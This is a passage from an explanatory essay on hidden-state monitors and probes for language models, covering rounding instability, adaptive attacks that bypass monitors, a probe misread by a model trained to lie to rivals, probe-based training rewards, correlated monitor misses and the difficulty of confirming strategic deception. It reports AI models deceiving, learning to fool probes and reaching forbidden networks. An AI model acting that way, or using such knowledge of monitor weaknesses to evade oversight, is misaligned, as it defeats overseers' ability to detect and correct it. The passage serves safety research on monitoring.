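One combination, Gemma-3-4B in float16, failed completely. The model produced values too large for the format, and most of its stored states became "not a number", an error value. Checking whether that value is above a threshold always returns false, so a simple monitor would raise no alarm. Khatri excluded these runs and advises operators to detect and reject such states.

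His tests used small batches and easy tasks. He expects safety monitors to be more sensitive because they run at low false-alarm rates on harder cases, where more scores may lie close to the threshold.

### Unstable neighbours

Khatri also checked whether each state kept the same ten nearest neighbours when the batch size changed. He measured overlap as the number of neighbours common to both runs divided by the number that appear in either. In bfloat16, the overlap was 0.95 at the prompt and about 0.45 by token 20, which means that roughly six of the ten neighbours were still the same at that token.

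Rounding error matters more for methods based on the local shape of the manifold than for linear probes. A linear probe compares one score with one threshold, so rounding changes the result only if the score was already very close to the threshold. A neighbour-based method compares many distances, and in thousands of dimensions many of them are nearly equal. If two reference states are at distances of 10.00 and 10.01, a change of 0.02 in one distance can swap their order.

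Some methods are more exposed than others. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics ranks reference prompts by distance, so a swap in that ranking can change its input directly, although it works at the prompt, where neighbours are fairly stable. Xu's detector averages the distances to the five nearest examples of each kind, so swapping two almost equally distant neighbours hardly changes the result. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't use neighbours. It could still magnify noise in directions where normal states vary little, but Khatri found that rounding noise tends to be smallest in those directions, at least among the 50 principal components he examined.

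The drop to 0.45 probably overstates the problem for a working monitor. Khatri recomputed every state in both runs, so the neighbours moved too, and by token 20 many of them belonged to different text. In a monitor with a stored set of reference states, only the new state would move. He also counted changed neighbours rather than changed verdicts, and many verdicts would stay the same if one harmless neighbour replaced another. Running a neighbour-based detector twice on the same conversations and counting the alarms that change would measure the effect directly.

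## Whether monitors can be bypassed and what that means for oversight

Determined users can bypass monitors of hidden states, and some training methods produce a model that passes its monitor without behaving any better. The companies that build these monitors acknowledge these problems. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques for Gemini do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. They cite an argument that a significant reduction may be impossible. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states that no defence is perfectly robust. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues for using probes during training but says that naive versions of this approach teach the model to fool the probe.

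Probes can also fail without any pressure on the model to evade them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a study of four models in which probes' average AUROC on unfamiliar data fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that never used them. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Gupta and Jenner that monitors of individual tokens became highly vulnerable under adversarial conditions, while attention probes and probes that take a maximum over tokens held up.

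A monitor that attackers can bypass may still slow them down a great deal. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking a system that combines probes with language-model classifiers. None found an attack that made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. An earlier version without probes had also survived its bounty programme, but experts outside the programme then broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. A test in which no attack succeeds therefore gives some indication of how much effort an attack takes, but the result depends on who the testers were.

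### Many states, one score

A monitor reduces a large hidden state to a single score, so many different states get the same score. A linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional state measures position along one direction and ignores the other 4,095, so it gives the same score to two computations that differ only in those. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the related point that when a probe used in research has low accuracy, either the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

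Distance-based methods use more of the state than a probe does. A Mahalanobis distance would flag an extreme value in a direction that a probe ignores, if normal states vary little in that direction. But it gives equal scores to states that are equally unusual in different directions, and it passes every state inside the threshold, regardless of how the model reached that state.

Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF) compresses 131,072 numbers for one prompt in Llama-3-8B into a single distance. LCF computes this distance before the model begins its answer, so nothing the model does while writing can affect it. A manifold image also discards nearly everything, since it usually keeps only two or three coordinates per state.

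Manifold methods therefore detect some states that a probe misses, but a harmful state can still lie inside the normal region. In the two fine-tuned models that Min and colleagues left out of their averages, even the best single layer separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of only about 0.67, although nobody had tried to make the two kinds of prompt look alike. Lowering the threshold would shrink the normal region but add to LCF's already frequent false alarms.

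The detection rates given earlier for LCF come from standard attacks that nobody had adapted to it. They don't show how well LCF would detect attacks from someone who knows how it works. Min and colleagues treat that as a separate test.

### A truth probe that may measure something else

A probe's score can also mean something other than what its designer intended. Jayabahu shows this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning lied to the rival on every test trial. A probe trained to find the true bit, using only conversations with allies, then ranked conversations with rivals almost perfectly backwards, with an average AUROC of 0.006.

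One might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. But in conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so the training data cannot settle which of them the probe measures. In conversations with rivals they are always opposites, and for one and the same probe

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1$$

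The score of 0.006 for truth is therefore a score of 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000, so the hidden states still contained it.

The better probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may only be reading a retained copy of the input. The ambiguity doesn't depend on either detail. A lie detector trained only on honest conversations could track what the model is about to say. Ruling this out requires labelled examples of deception, which are hard to get.

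### Training a model with probes

Probes are a tempting source of training rewards because they are cheap. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) estimate that the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes, compared with about $344,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search. They used the probes to train Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own false claims. Two probes locate claims that are probably false, and two others score the model's attempts to fix them. Those scores form part of the reward.

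A model rewarded for its probe scores could learn to raise them without improving the behavior the probes are meant to measure. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text written by the model being trained. The model being trained could therefore raise its score only by changing its text, not by changing its hidden states alone. The reward also required the text to be legible and on topic.

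The full system, which picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction, reduced false claims by 58 percent. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. After training, the reward probes selected equally good corrections whether they ran on the frozen copy or on the trained model, although this comparison covers only one training run. The probes that detect false claims still worked on the trained model. Between 85 and 88 percent of their alarms were correct, and they caught 56 to 61 percent of the false claims.

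Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues ran the experiment, cites it as evidence that training with a probe need not ruin the probe. The experiment supports this, but only to a limited extent. The probes that detect false claims weren't used to compute the reward, so it is less surprising that they still worked than that the reward probes did. Writing a good correction was also a fairly easy way to earn the reward, whereas a model might more easily learn to hide some other behaviour than to stop it. Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation could change the result. The forum post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the general objection that optimising against any interpretability technique eventually degrades it, but its author doesn't know whether Goodfire's approach is different enough to avoid this.

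Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools run constantly, so they must use little compute, while tests before release can be slower and more thorough. However, Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so training that defeats one might also weaken the others.

Keeping a monitor out of the reward also doesn't fully protect it. If developers train ten versions of a model and release the one that scores best on the monitor, that score is no longer an independent check on the released version.

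### Retesting after training

Further training can make a monitor's threshold wrong even when the monitor still ranks examples well. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a probe that separates problems whose answer can be derived from problems whose answer can't. On the original model it was 99 percent accurate, with positive scores meaning "derivable". The researchers then applied it unchanged after reinforcement learning. In ten runs from the same starting model, underivable problems averaged between +2 and +13, so the old cutoff would have classified the average one as derivable. Derivable problems averaged +22 to +27, and the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so an operator who checked only the AUROC would have seen little wrong.

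A new cutoff would fix most of this, but retraining the probe on well-behaved examples can make things worse. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, one probe was kept fixed across 14 versions of a system prompt, and its AUROC on conversations with rivals was always at least 0.875. Probes retrained for each version, again using only conversations with allies, ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. On one version, the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the retrained one 0.080. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, so a retest needs bad cases as well as good ones to detect this failure.

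### Monitors that miss the same cases

Operators can also combine several monitors and hope that one catches what another misses. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful cases, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

$$0.1^2 + \rho \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09\rho$$

If two monitors each miss 10 percent of cases, both miss the same case 1 percent of the time when their misses are independent, 5.5 percent when the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 10 percent when they always miss the same cases. A weaker second monitor can therefore be more useful than a stronger one whose misses are correlated with the first's. For example, if the second monitor misses 20 percent of cases, independently of the first, both miss only 2 percent.

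Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They analyze seven methods of making models safe, mostly through training, and tentatively conclude that many of the methods can fail in the same ways. They don't analyze monitors, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

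Language models often serve as second-stage monitors, and their errors overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to test questions and found that when two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. For two models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, the figure was more than 99 percent. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so upgrading both monitors may mean that each misses less but a larger share of the remaining misses overlap. The paper tested question answering rather than monitoring, so an operator would have to measure how often two particular monitors miss the same harmful case.

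Probes and text classifiers seem to complement each other. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe combined with a separate language-model classifier was more robust than either alone, and the Gemini cascade benefited in the same way. Results on a fixed test set can still make a combination look more robust than it is, because attackers will concentrate on the cases both monitors miss, however rare those are on average.

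### Labelled misuse and unconfirmed deception

A security expert can read a user's request and judge whether it asks for help with an attack, so developers can collect labelled cases of misuse, even if some of the judgements are difficult. Deception by the model itself is much harder to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that the field lacks the confirmed examples needed to test a detector. The paper covers strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Labelling a case requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

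Misleading behaviour often has a simpler explanation than deliberate deception. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, while a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the circumstances to tell these cases apart. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it probably isn't reasoning about the owner's beliefs. Researchers can run similar tests on a language model by changing its prompt, but each case needs careful investigation.

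Role-play also makes it harder to tell when a detector has made a mistake. One prompt in MASK, a dataset that tests honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. When asked who would send prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A detector that doesn't flag such an example may be wrong, or it may be right because the model isn't trying to fool anyone.

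Prompts may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They think its belief about its identity may have changed, in which case "I am Qwen" would be an honest mistake.

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by using cases where the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive, which usually makes the label clear. But a detector that does well on these cases may only be recognising talk of deception, and this labelling method would mark unspoken deception as honest. Training a model to deceive gives researchers more control over its behaviour, but its motives can remain just as unclear. Detectors built on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but checking that would still require confirmed cases of strategic deception.

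This difficulty affects OpenAI's probes for misbehaviour by its own agents more directly than Google's probes for cyber misuse. Some misbehaviour, such as reaching a forbidden network, is easy to confirm from an agent's actions. But confirming it does not establish whether the agent also meant to mislead its supervisors, and neither would a high AUROC on role-played lies.

### Review, blocking and certification

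Sorting cases for human review is the least demanding use of a monitor, because the monitor only has to do better than the reviewers' other ways of choosing cases. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and reviewers have time to read about 1,000. If they chose at random, they would find on average one harmful conversation for every 10,000 they read. A monitor that detects only 20 percent of harmful conversations, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, would flag about 1,020 conversations, 20 of them harmful. It would miss the other 80, but a random sample of unflagged conversations, like OpenAI's, might reveal some of them.

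Blocking requests automatically requires a lower false-alarm rate, because false alarms affect users directly. In a trial that ran on live traffic without affecting users, the system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. Its predecessor refused 0.38 percent, which they say limited its practical use. At its average false-alarm rates in the backdoor tests, LCF would block at least 12.5 percent of harmless requests.

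A monitor that blocks must also withstand repeated attempts to bypass it. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 percent. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing probes with user-level measures. For example, an operator could restrict an account after several alarms, making it harder for the user to keep trying until the monitor misses an attempt.

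Certifying a model as safe is the most demanding use, because it treats the absence of an alarm as evidence. Suppose developers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is strategically deceptive. They test it with a monitor that detects 90 percent of deceptive models and raises false alarms on 5 percent of honest ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 1.2\%$$

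If training has taught deceptive models to look normal, the monitor may flag only 5 percent of them, the same rate as for honest models. When a model passes, the chance that it is deceptive is then still 10 percent, the same as before the test.

The value of a pass therefore depends on how often the monitor detects the kind of deception developers fear. To show with 95 percent confidence that this detection rate is at least 90 percent, developers would need the monitor to catch all of 29 independent, confirmed cases, by the same calculation as for calibration sets. The cases would also have to resemble the deception of future models, including models that have learned not to write their intentions down. An alarm can be useful with less evidence, since it can justify delaying a release while people investigate, even if nobody knows how many deceptive models the monitor would miss.
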